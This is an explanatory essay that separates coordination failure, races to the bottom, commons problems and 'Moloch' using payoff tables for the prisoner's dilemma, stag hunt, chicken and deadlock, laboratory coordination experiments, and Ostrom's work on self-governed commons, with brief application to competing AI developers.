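# Moloch, Races to the Bottom and Coordination Failure: How the Terms Differ and Which Matters Most for AI

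## Basic ideas from game theory

In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, given what the others do, and all end up worse off than they could have been. Standard examples are fishing fleets that empty a sea and depositors who ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Common names for such situations are coordination failure, race to the bottom, tragedy of the commons and "Moloch". Moloch is the blogger Scott Alexander's word for competition in which those who sacrifice some other value prosper and drive out those who do not.

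Many writers treat these terms as interchangeable. Ruby and Ravid, in *Moloch*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum (a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend), describe Moloch as "a bad Nash equilibrium. A trap." Their examples include the prisoner's dilemma, the Malthusian trap, arms races and races to the bottom. The linguistics blog Language Log, in *Moloch's bargain*, quotes the abstract of a 2025 paper on AI systems under market pressure, which uses both "Moloch's Bargain for AI" and "a race to the bottom" for the same effect. Academic usage is not much more consistent. Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) note that what sociologists call social dilemmas are also known as "problems of collective action", "tragedy of the commons" and "public goods problems".

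This does harm because no single remedy works for everything under the four names. Several American legal scholars have described bank runs as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each depositor would want to withdraw whatever the others did. McAdams (2008), in *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma*, objects that withdrawing is a nuisance, so a depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank has no reason to withdraw. Depositors in a run lack confidence in each other, and a credible guarantee on deposits can supply it without forbidding anyone to withdraw. Assurance about what others will do would fail in the textbook case of a fishing fleet, because a captain who learns for certain that the other boats will hold back has, if anything, a better reason to go out.

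### Equilibrium, dominance, Pareto improvement, externality

A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Because the definition covers only changes by a single party, an equilibrium can be excellent or terrible for everyone.

A *dominant strategy* is a party's best choice whatever the others do. A party that has one does not need to know what the others want or intend to do.

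A *Pareto improvement*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no such change is available. In a collective action problem, a Pareto improvement exists, but no party can bring it about alone. In most of the cases that matter here, the improvement would benefit every party.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party who causes it. Factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing is a negative externality.

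### Prisoner's dilemma

In each of the games below, two parties, A and B, choose once and at the same time between restraint and defection. Restraint might mean a smaller catch, a higher safety standard or a slower pace of work, and defection means refusing it. A party's payoff is T if it defects alone, R if both restrain, P if both defect and S if it restrains alone. The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains. The tables list A's payoff first. For a single round of play, only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact values.

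Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists. In it, a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners freedom if he confesses and the other stays silent, in which case the silent one gets a heavy sentence. If both confess, they get a moderate sentence, and if neither does, a light one. The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for confessing alone, R for mutual silence, P for mutual confession and S for staying silent alone. Their values here are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

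| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 for restraint and 5 for defection. If B defects, A gets 0 for restraint and 1 for defection. Defection is therefore the dominant strategy for A, and by the same reasoning for B. In the only equilibrium, both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Trust does not help, because even if A is certain that B will show restraint, A gets two points more by defecting.

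When A switches from restraint to defection, it imposes an externality on B. If B is restrained, A gains 2 and B loses 3. If B defects, A gains 1 and B loses 4.

To reach the better outcome, the players need something that makes defection worse for each of them than restraint, such as an agreement with an enforceable penalty. With these numbers, a fine of more than 2 on each defector makes restraint the dominant strategy.

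### Assurance game

The assurance game, or stag hunt, goes back to a story by Rousseau. Hunters surround a stag, which they can catch only if they all stay in position. A hunter who leaves to chase a passing rabbit gets a small meal, and those who stayed get nothing. The payoffs are ordered R > T > P > S, here 4, 3, 2 and 0.

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
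| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now the best reply to restraint is restraint (4 against 3), and the best reply to defection is defection (2 against 0), so neither strategy is dominant. Mutual restraint and mutual defection are both equilibria, and both players prefer mutual restraint. They may still fail to reach it, because restraint is the risky choice. If p is the probability that B restrains, A expects 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from defection, so restraint is better only when p is above two thirds. A player who thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to restrain therefore does better to defect, even though neither player would gain by exploiting the other's restraint.

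Each player needs good evidence that the other will show restraint. A bare promise is weaker evidence than it looks, at least with this ordering of payoffs, because a player who secretly means to defect still does better if the other shows restraint (3 rather than 2), and so has a motive to make the same promise.

### Chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road. If one swerves, that driver loses face, but if neither does, both lose much more. Biologists and some economists call the game hawk-dove. The payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P. Here they are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same numbers as in the prisoner's dilemma but with the values of S and P swapped.

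| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver's best reply is to swerve if the other holds course and to hold course if the other swerves. Each equilibrium therefore has one winner and one loser, and the players prefer different equilibria. With these payoffs, A does best to hold course whenever the chance that B will swerve is above one third. If each player puts the other's chance of swerving at one half, both hold course and crash.

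Chicken only partly fits the strict definition of a collective action problem, because the crash is not an equilibrium and neither of the two equilibria leaves room for a Pareto improvement. Holzinger (2012), in *Inequality in Collective Action Problems*, argues for a wider definition that covers every difficulty that strategic interaction creates in achieving joint gains, and she classifies chicken among "disagreement problems". That seems sensible, because the players do risk a shared disaster, even though neither would choose it knowing what the other was about to do.

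To avoid the crash, the players need either a way to settle who will give way before both have committed, or an enforceable agreement that both will give way.

A weak remedy can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. If each defector in the prisoner's dilemma table is fined 1.5, defecting alone brings 3.5, still more than the 3 for mutual restraint. But mutual defection now brings −0.5, which is worse than restraining alone, so the payoffs are ordered as in chicken.

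### Deadlock

In deadlock the order is T > P > R > S. Both parties would rather have mutual defection than mutual restraint.

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the game called Deadlock, defection is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the example of an arms race between two powers that both prefer racing to arms control. No other outcome is better for both, so an agreement would be useful only if their goals changed, or if they came to expect greater losses from racing.

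Deadlock gets much less attention than the other games, probably because there is so little to solve in it, but it matters for diagnosis. Two rivals who defect round after round could be in either Deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma. The games differ only in whether the rivals prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and mutual cooperation never happens in either case. Oye's advice to students of international politics was "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock" before asking why a common interest went unrealised. He drew on Wagner, who argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars explain with them.

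### How little separates the games

Swapping T and R in the prisoner's dilemma ranking gives an assurance game, swapping P and S gives chicken, and swapping R and P gives deadlock. McAdams makes this point about assurance and chicken and calls the differences trivial. A very small change in the payoffs can be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into one of the others.

A prisoner's dilemma can become an assurance game because of how contributions add up to a common good (Heckathorn 1996). If the first contributions achieve little and the last ones a great deal, partial cooperation is worth less to everybody, including the defector. The payoff for defecting alone (T) then falls below the payoff for mutual cooperation (R). For example, a sea wall with a gap in it protects nobody, so a household that doesn't build its own stretch is flooded too.

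Careful people confuse these games without noticing. In a 1989 opinion, the American judge Frank Easterbrook described a prisoner's dilemma in which a prisoner who confesses gets a year in jail, one who keeps silent while the other confesses gets five, and both go free if both keep silent. With those payoffs, each prisoner does best to keep silent if the other does, so the game is an assurance game. McAdams found the same mistake in several law journals and suspects that it comes from imagining a realistic prosecutor who cannot convict anybody without a confession. When he searched a database of law reviews in 2008, he found 3,051 documents that mentioned the prisoner's dilemma and 121 that mentioned the assurance game or stag hunt.

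McAdams argues, partly from a count of possible games, that this imbalance doesn't reflect the world. If each of two players ranks the four outcomes of such a table without ties, there are 78 strategically different games, and Holzinger classifies only four of them as the prisoner's dilemma type. The count is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody knows how often each pattern of payoffs occurs in life. Holzinger acknowledges this, noting that games are models and that analysts pick the one that suits their question.

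A recent study of AI risks supports her point. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks to six simple games. The model classified 604 of them as involving real strategic interaction and matched these to three games each on average. The researchers instructed it to be inclusive, which raises that average. When they had the risks expanded into detailed scenarios, each built for a single game, two human readers gave the same classification for 26 of 30 sampled scenarios. So the vagueness seems to come mostly from the short descriptions. To tell which game "Companies race to build more capable systems" describes, one has to know how the companies rank the four outcomes.

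### What the tables leave out

Even a correct payoff table doesn't show where a gain comes from, how play unfolds over time, or who survives. The terms "coordination failure", "commons problem", "race to the bottom" and "Moloch" differ on exactly these points.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same payoff of 5 for a lone defector may represent fish from a sea that no one owns or customers taken from the other player. Some of the difference appears in games with more than two players. In the standard public goods game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, each player can pay into a pot that an organiser multiplies and shares out equally. Everyone benefits equally from other people's contributions, and the temptation to keep one's money stays the same however much others contribute. On an overgrazed pasture, the benefit of other people's restraint goes almost entirely to those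 who keep grazing, so the temptation to graze grows as more of the others hold back. *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision* (Hovi 1986) shows that some public goods problems are better modelled as chicken or as a variant of the assurance game.

A table of this kind also leaves out time, because it assumes that the parties move once and simultaneously. Repetition can change the result. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with a probability d after each round that there will be another. Each restrains until the other defects, then defects in every later round. Mutual restraint gives each player an expected total of 3/(1 − d). Defecting now gives 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good if d is one half or more, so two players who expect to keep meeting can sustain it without an outside enforcer.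 Nash pointed out this possibility in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment.

Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is harder in practice than in the formula. McAdams notes that the players must first agree on what counts as restraint, which is itself a coordination problem. For example, if two countries promise each other low tariffs and one then passes a health law that happens to keep out the other's goods, the second may see a breach and retaliate. To the first country, that retaliation looks like an unprovoked breach.

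A payoff table doesn't show whether a player survives, since a payoff of 0 may stand for a poor year or for bankruptcy. The difference is irrelevant if the parties play only once, but decisive when a bankrupt firm leaves its market to the rival that bankrupted it. Evolutionary versions of the prisoner's dilemma account for survival by letting players with higher payoffs multiply faster, so the mix of players changes from round to round even if no individual changes strategy. The table also leaves out people outside the game. Two rivals in deadlock may be content with mutual defection even though it harms a third party, whose losses the table doesn't include.

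## Coordination failure in the narrow and the broad sense

In the narrow sense, used in economics, a coordination failure is a situation in which the parties are in one equilibrium when another would be better for all of them. For example, two players who both defect in the assurance game would be better off if both chose restraint, and neither would then want to switch back. Two players who both defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma would also be better off if both chose restraint, but that outcome is not an equilibrium, so they could not count on staying there. In the broad sense, any collective action problem is a coordination failure.

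The narrow sense became established in macroeconomics. In 1983 the economist John Bryant published a model of an economy that can settle in any of a continuous range of equilibria with underemployment. In such models, as Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit explain in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, no firm wants to expand production unless it is sure that other firms will too, and if none does, all of them lose. Some economists explain the poverty of whole countries in the same way. Industrialisation might be profitable if many sectors attempted it together, even though no sector could break even alone.

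According to Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993), Russell Cooper and Andrew John showed in 1988 that many of these situations have a similar form because they involve *strategic complementarities*, meaning that the more others do, the more a party gains by doing more itself. In the assurance game, A loses 2 by choosing restraint over defection if B defects, but gains 1 if B restrains. In the prisoner's dilemma, A loses 1 by choosing restraint if B defects and 2 if B restrains, so B's restraint gives A a stronger reason to defect.

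Devetag and Ortmann (2006) point out in *When and Why?* that economists occasionally use "coordination failure" in a different sense, to mean that the parties fail to reach any equilibrium at all. Two drivers who crash in a game of chicken are an example.

### Risk dominance

In the assurance game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, restraint is the better choice only for a player who thinks the probability that the other will choose restraint is above two thirds. A player who thinks it is one half expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from defection.

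The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten generalised the comparison at one half. In a game with two players and two choices, an action is *risk dominant* if it is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. Defection is risk dominant in this game, even though mutual restraint is the better equilibrium for both players. If mutual restraint gave each player 6 instead of 4, a player would need to be only 40 per cent sure that the other would show restraint. Restraint would then be risk dominant as well as better for both, though the game would still have the same two equilibria.

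People don't always choose the risk-dominant action. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments on the stag hunt, with 970 subjects and 18 versions of the game. In the two versions where hunting the stag was risk dominant, most subjects were hunting it by the eighth round. In the other versions, the share hunting the stag ranged from nobody in some sessions to everybody in others. They then ran a new experiment in which subjects faced sixteen stag hunts at once, and concluded that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to choose the stag.

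Dal Bó and colleagues used a graded measure that did better, the size of the stag's basin of attraction. This is the highest probability a player can give to the other hunting hare before the stag stops being worth the risk. It is one third in the assurance game above and three fifths in the version that pays 6. The larger the basin, the more subjects hunted the stag, and the effect grew with experience. Even so, experiments with the same basin sometimes had very different results. When the basin was one fifth, subjects did better in experiments where they could expect to meet the same partner more often.

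### The minimum-effort experiments

The best-known evidence of coordination failure comes from a game for larger groups. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had students at Texas A&M University choose a whole number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, sets out the payoff rule. In each round a student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the student's own effort. For three of the seven effort levels, this gives the following payoffs in dollars:

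| Own effort | Lowest in group: 7 | Lowest in group: 4 | Lowest in group: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| **4** | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | 0.70 |

If everyone chooses the same number, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. A student who goes one step higher pays 10 cents more and earns nothing extra, while one who goes one step lower saves 10 cents but loses 20. The game therefore has seven equilibria, ranging from $1.30 each when everyone chooses effort 7 to $0.70 each when everyone chooses effort 1. Nobody profits from anybody else's low effort, so no student is tempted to exploit the others.

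The groups had 14 to 16 members, who played ten rounds without talking and learned only the lowest number chosen after each round. Their choices varied widely at first but fell quickly, and by the tenth round 72 per cent of the students chose effort 1. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit report that none of the seven groups had a minimum above 4 in any round, and none kept a minimum above 1 for more than three rounds.

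The students understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, so that choosing a high number carried no risk, 84 per cent chose 7 immediately and 96 per cent had reached it by the fifth round. After the cost was restored, 84 per cent dropped to 1 within five rounds.

When students played in pairs under the same payoff rule, 90 per cent of those who kept the same partner reached effort 7 within seven rounds, even though they had previously played in the large groups where effort collapsed. Students who got a new partner each round showed no clear trend.

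Crawford attributes the collapse to *strategic uncertainty*, uncertainty about what other players will do even when the rules and payoffs are clear. Small doubts about each player add up to a large doubt about the group. Suppose that each of the other players independently chooses 7 with probability q and otherwise chooses 1. Choosing 7 then pays more than choosing 1 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. That requires q to be above 50 per cent with one other player and above 95 per cent with fourteen.

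Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, use a generalisation of risk dominance to derive a rule of thumb for the effect of group size. The rule compares the number of players with the benefit of one more unit of minimum effort divided by the cost of one more unit of a player's own effort. Players should settle on the highest effort if there are fewer of them than this ratio, and on the lowest if there are more. In the Texas experiment the benefit was 20 cents and the cost was 10, so the ratio was 2. Groups of 14 to 16 are far above it and pairs are exactly on it, which fits the aimless play of the pairs who changed partners. Fixed partners probably did better because each could use a high choice in one round to encourage the other in the next.

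A companion experiment replaced the group's minimum with its median. Groups of nine then usually settled at the median of their first round, so chance at the start decided which equilibrium they reached. Devetag and Ortmann warn against comparing the two experiments directly, because the median game also punished large deviations much more heavily. The contrast therefore doesn't establish that groups are safe from collapse when no single laggard can hold them back.

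### What helps groups to coordinate

These results persuaded many economists that coordination failure is common. In a 2006 working paper, Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that coordination failure is "likely to be the exception rather than the rule", in the laboratory and outside it. They found that groups coordinated successfully more often when the best equilibrium paid more or when effort cost less. More rounds with smaller stakes also helped, apparently because students were freer to experiment, though play still did not fully converge on the best outcome. In one experiment with 101 effort levels instead of seven and twice as many rounds, groups tended to raise their effort gradually.

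Talking helps, at least in pairs. Russell Cooper and three colleagues used a stag hunt in which hunting the stag together was worth 1,000 points, hunting it alone was worth nothing, and hunting hare was worth 800 regardless. Without communication, pairs repeatedly failed to coordinate. Failures were still frequent when one player could send a message, but disappeared when both could. The payoffs may explain why the messages were credible. A player who intends to hunt hare gets 800 whatever the other does, and so has no reason to lie about it. In the assurance game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, a defector does have a reason to lie, so promises deserve less trust.

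In larger groups it matters that everyone knows what everyone else has heard. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit gave each student a written instruction to choose the highest effort. Groups with fixed membership overcame the problem if the experimenter also read the instruction aloud, so that everyone knew the others had received it. In groups that changed every round, the instruction was not enough, and only a bonus for success worked. Roberto Weber started with pairs, which coordinate easily, and added members slowly. The resulting large groups kept up their high effort.

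Gentle measures had limited success in other experiments. Andreas Blume and Ortmann let groups of nine announce their intended effort before each round of the Texas game. This raised earnings, but in only one of eight sessions did everyone choose 7 throughout. Dong and colleagues made the game harder by lowering the benefit of coordination relative to the cost of effort, then gave each group a leader who either suggested an effort level or publicly chose first. Neither kind of leader could raise the minimum effort in a group already stuck at the lowest level. Among groups without such a history, only 30 to 40 per cent kept their minimum from falling that low. The main problem was that a sizeable minority of followers chose the lowest effort whatever the leader did, and one such person is enough to waste everyone else's effort.

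The later experiments show that people aren't bound to end up in the worst equilibrium. They don't show that failure is rare outside the laboratory, because the experimenters chose the payoffs and group sizes. More usefully, they show that several of the successful remedies worked without punishing anyone. People could still make the low choice, but they stopped once they had reason to think the others would stop too.

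### Agreements that enforce themselves

Political scientists arrived at a similar distinction when they asked why some treaties have inspectors and others do not. In 1982 Arthur Stein separated dilemmas of common interests, in which all parties want to secure a particular outcome, from dilemmas of common aversions, in which all want to avoid a particular outcome. He wrote that common interests call for "collaboration" and common aversions for "coordination". Duncan Snidal made much the same distinction in 1985, between the prisoner's dilemma and coordination games. Fearon (1998) lists some of Stein's examples in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. The strategic arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union and the coffee-exporting countries' deal to divide the market were attempts at collaboration. Product standards and the conventions for radio and air traffic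 were coordination.

The difference is what a party gains by breaking its word. Suppose A and B have agreed on restraint, and A expects B to comply. In the assurance game, A gets 4 by complying and 3 by cheating, so the agreement needs no enforcement as long as A keeps expecting B to comply. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 3 by complying and 5 by cheating, so A's confidence in B gives it a reason to cheat. Somebody has to detect the breach and impose a penalty that exceeds the gain of 2. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be more than 4, and if they catch one in ten, more than 20.

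Inspection can also be useful in an assurance game, but for a different reason. A feels safe complying only if it knows that B is complying too. An inspector who can publish findings but cannot punish anyone may therefore be enough.

McAdams thinks that legal scholars overlook such cases because the prisoner's dilemma suits them so well. Played once, it has a single equilibrium, so a scholar who knows the payoffs can predict the outcome without studying history or culture. It also makes legal penalties unusually easy to justify, since everyone is better off with them. Games with several equilibria lack both advantages. He gives the example of two guilty prisoners who will go free if they tell the same false alibi but who never agreed on one. Each would say "at the movies" or "out hunting" if he knew that the other would say it. Threatening to punish them would not help them match their stories,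 but a short message between their cells would. Lawmakers can solve the same kind of problem by announcing which side of the road to drive on, because each driver then knows what to expect from the others.

Coordination can also involve conflict, as in the game that economists call *battle of the sexes*, where both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. In McAdams's example, A gets 3 and B gets 1 if both choose A's favourite, the payoffs are reversed if both choose B's, and neither gets anything if they choose differently. Two firms are in roughly this situation when they need a common technical standard but have each built their products around their own. They may take years to settle on a standard, but once they have, neither wants to leave it. Stein's category of coordination includes such disputes. Reassurance would not help resolve them, because the parties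 do not doubt each other's intentions.

### Repeated dealings and bargaining

The distinction between the two kinds of agreement is less sharp when the same parties keep meeting. Dal Bó and colleagues note that a suitably simplified version of an endlessly repeated game can be reduced to a stag hunt. An example is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, played with a three-in-four chance of another round after each one. Each player either restrains until the other defects, as before, or defects from the start. The expected total payoffs are as follows.

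| | B restrains conditionally | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains conditionally** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **A always defects** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is an assurance game, and an easy one, since A should restrain if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that B will. If the chance of another round were 60 per cent, A would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that B would restrain. Rivals who expect a long future together can therefore be in a coordination failure in the narrow sense, even though each round on its own is a prisoner's dilemma. They still have to notice each other's breaches, because the threat to stop cooperating replaces the outside penalty and only deters cheating that can be seen.

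Fearon has a more basic objection to sorting problems into coordination and prisoner's dilemmas. Almost any treaty on arms, trade or the environment could take many forms, and the states involved prefer different ones. They must first bargain over the terms, which resembles battle of the sexes, and then stop each other from cheating, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks only a very few agreements, such as guidelines for air traffic control, more or less enforce themselves. If he is right, most negotiations involve both problems and shouldn't be classified as just one.

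Fearon models this as bargaining followed by a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He finds that the prospect of a long relationship makes cheating less attractive, as in the table above, but also gives each side more reason to hold out for good terms, because they will last longer. Suppose that in the same prisoner's dilemma one side could win a concession worth 1 extra point per round by delaying agreement for one round. It loses 2 points by delaying, the difference between mutual restraint and mutual defection. If there is a one-in-two chance of each further round, the concession is worth 1 point in total and the delay is not worthwhile. If the chance is nine in ten, the concession is worth 9 points and the delay is worthwhile. Two parties who reason like this may go on defecting for a long time while each waits for the other to give in. Fearon suggests that this account explains the arms competition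 of the early Cold War better than the usual one does.

The narrow concept is still useful, but his argument means that one dispute can contain several obstacles, and that removing one may leave the parties stuck at another. States may fail to agree on terms even when they trust each other completely, or they may agree on terms but have good reason to distrust each other.

### The broad sense

Writers on AI and society often use "coordination failure" for all of this. Ruby and Ravid's description of Moloch as a bad Nash equilibrium is equally broad. The broad sense is useful for saying that an outcome nobody wanted came about without malice or stupidity. But it leaves open whether the better outcome would be stable if the parties reached it, and most of the practical questions depend on that.

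Two AI developers might both release new models before they finish testing them. If each would prefer to wait as long as the other did, they have a coordination failure in the narrow sense, and credible evidence that both are waiting could end it. If each would rather release early while the other waits, the same evidence only makes an early release more tempting. If both want a common testing rule but each wants one that suits its own products, they have a bargaining problem, which neither evidence nor penalties will solve.

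When somebody can fine defectors, mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game is worse than the reverse. A fine of more than 2 for each defector makes restraint dominant in both games, so somebody who mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma may build more enforcement than necessary but will still get restraint. Reassurance works only in the assurance game, which is a reason to be cautious about calling something a mere failure to coordinate. Where nobody can levy the fine, as is often the case between rival states, mistaking an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma can be just as harmful, because the parties may give up on an agreement that would have held without any enforcement.

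## Commons problems such as overfishing and pollution

In a commons problem, users take too much from a shared resource or put too much waste into it, because each bears only part of the damage it causes. Most textbook cases are prisoner's dilemmas with many players. They differ in who suffers the damage, which largely determines whether the users have any reason to agree on a limit.

### Gordon's fishery and Hardin's pasture

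The modern theory of commons problems began with work on fisheries. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in fisheries happens because the sea yields no economic rent, which is what a resource earns beyond the cost of working it. The owner of a good field can keep that surplus and would lose it by overworking the land, but nobody owns the fish in the open sea, so any surplus attracts more boats until it is gone.

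Suppose each boat in a fishery lands fish worth 100 − n dollars a day when n boats are fishing, and a day at sea costs each boat $20. With 40 boats, each makes a profit of $40 and the fleet makes $1,600, the most it can. A 41st boat would still make $39, so its owner sends it out, but its arrival lowers the profit of each of the other 40 by a dollar and leaves the fleet a dollar worse off. Boats keep joining until there are 80 and none makes a profit. The 80 boats together land fish worth $1,600 a day, $800 less than 40 boats would.

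The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous with *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), in which he imagined herdsmen on a pasture open to everybody. Each keeps the whole gain from an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals. Hardin concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that the argument was not new. Hardin acknowledged that Lloyd had made it in lectures in the 1830s, but he did not mention Gordon, or Scott, who had published on the same subject in 1955.

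Economists have also objected to Hardin's diagnosis. Karpoff (2021) calls the essay conceptually flawed because it blames free choice in a world of limited capacity, and so arrives at coercive regulation as the remedy. Earlier work, including Gordon's, looked instead at who holds rights over the resource. In practice the two approaches are closer than this suggests, at least in Hardin's discussion of crowded national parks. His options were to sell the parks, or to keep them public and allocate entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. He thought all of these objectionable but better than doing nothing. Each option replaces free entry with a rule about access, which Gordon's fishery also lacks.

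### Shared stocks and shared sinks

Hardin treated pollution as the same tragedy in reverse, with people putting something into the commons instead of taking something out. The incentive is similar, because a factory that discharges waste saves the whole cost of treating it and suffers only part of the harm.

Overfishing and pollution often differ in whom they harm. Overfishing depletes a stock that the fishers themselves live on, so every captain both contributes to the damage and suffers from it. If they could agree on a quota and enforce it, they would all earn more. Pollution may mainly harm people who discharge no waste themselves, such as residents of a town downstream of several tanneries. Even if the tanners trusted one another completely and could enforce any agreement, they could still decide to keep polluting because others bear most of the harm.

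The remedies also differ because air and flowing water are hard to fence. Someone can own a pasture or sell licences for a fishery, but for pollution Hardin recommended laws or taxes that make it cheaper for polluters to treat their waste than to discharge it.

### The fish farms

A much-quoted example from *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) falls between the two cases. A lake has a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm pollutes the water with its waste, which costs every farm on the lake, including the polluter, $1 a month. With a thousand farms polluting, each loses $1,000 a month and nobody makes any money. A filter that removes all of a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

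| Farms without a filter | Profit of a farm with a filter | Profit of a farm without one | Total for the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

The first farmer to switch off his filter, whom Alexander calls Steve, saves $300 a month and suffers $1 of damage from his own waste. He earns $999 and the others $699. Any other farmer would also gain $299 by switching off, however many have already done so, so switching off is the dominant strategy. By the time 400 farms are running without filters, Steve earns $600, less than he did when everybody filtered. He proposes a pact, and everyone signs except one farmer, who now earns $999, and others start to abandon the pact. A fine of more than $299 a month for running without a filter would make breaking the pact unprofitable.

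Steve's extra $299 comes entirely from no longer paying a bill. He sells no more fish than before and takes no customers from his neighbours. He would gain just as much if every farm sold its fish in a different country and none had heard of the others. A commons problem therefore requires no rivalry, only that a user can save or earn money by an act whose harm falls mostly on others.

The damage also depends on the number of users. If the lake had only 200 farms and none used filters, the waste would cost each farm $200, leaving it with $800. If all of them used filters, each would earn $700, so nobody would want filters and the farms would be in deadlock. Above 300 farms, they face a prisoner's dilemma, even though no farmer has become greedier. Hardin similarly remarked that his grandfather's saying, that flowing water purifies itself every ten miles, was near enough to the truth when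 fewer people lived along the rivers.

Whether polluters gain from a pact depends on how much of the harm falls on them. Suppose that, in the example, a river now carries 80 per cent of the harm out of the lake to a town. The thousand farms each earn $800 without filters and would still earn $700 with them. They no longer have a collective action problem among themselves, and a pact would make them poorer. Meanwhile the town loses $800,000 a month so that the farms can save $300,000 on filters. With these numbers, the farms want a pact only if at least 30 per cent of the harm stays in the lake. Below that, they will install filters only if a regulator or court makes them, or if the town pays.

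### Commons that users govern themselves

Hardin's herdsmen never talk to each other or make a rule. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people sharing a resource did talk and make rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter, so each family's use of the common land is limited by the hay it grows on its own land. A local official fines those who exceed their quota and keeps half the fine.

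In the early 1970s, about a hundred fishers at Alanya, Turkey, came close to ruin by fighting over the best fishing sites. After years of trial and error, they drew up a list of named sites, spaced far enough apart that the nets did not block one another. Every September they draw lots for a starting site, and each boat then moves one site along every day, so that everyone gets a turn at the good ones. Enforcement takes almost no effort, because the fisher whose turn it is will find anyone who takes a good site on the wrong day.

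Ostrom also studied failures, including other Turkish fisheries where nobody managed to limit the number of boats. She compared them with the successes and drew out eight design principles for commons that last. The boundaries of the resource and of the group entitled to use it are clear. The rules suit local conditions, and most of the people who live under them can take part in changing them. Monitors are users or answer to users. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious breaches. Users have a cheap way to settle disputes, and the government lets them organise. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, the local bodies are part of larger ones.

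These patterns come from a modest number of cases, and communities that destroyed their commons centuries ago have left fewer records than those that kept them. But the wider evidence also goes against Hardin's prediction. Feeny and colleagues reviewed two decades of research and found that private, state and communal ownership can all work. They argue that the trouble lies mainly in open access, the situation Hardin assumed and called a commons, where nobody can keep anybody out.

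Most of Ostrom's principles are ways to change payoffs or provide information without an outside ruler. Users who expect to share a pasture for generations are in a repeated game, monitoring lets them see when someone breaks the rules, and a small first penalty keeps one mistake from ending the arrangement.

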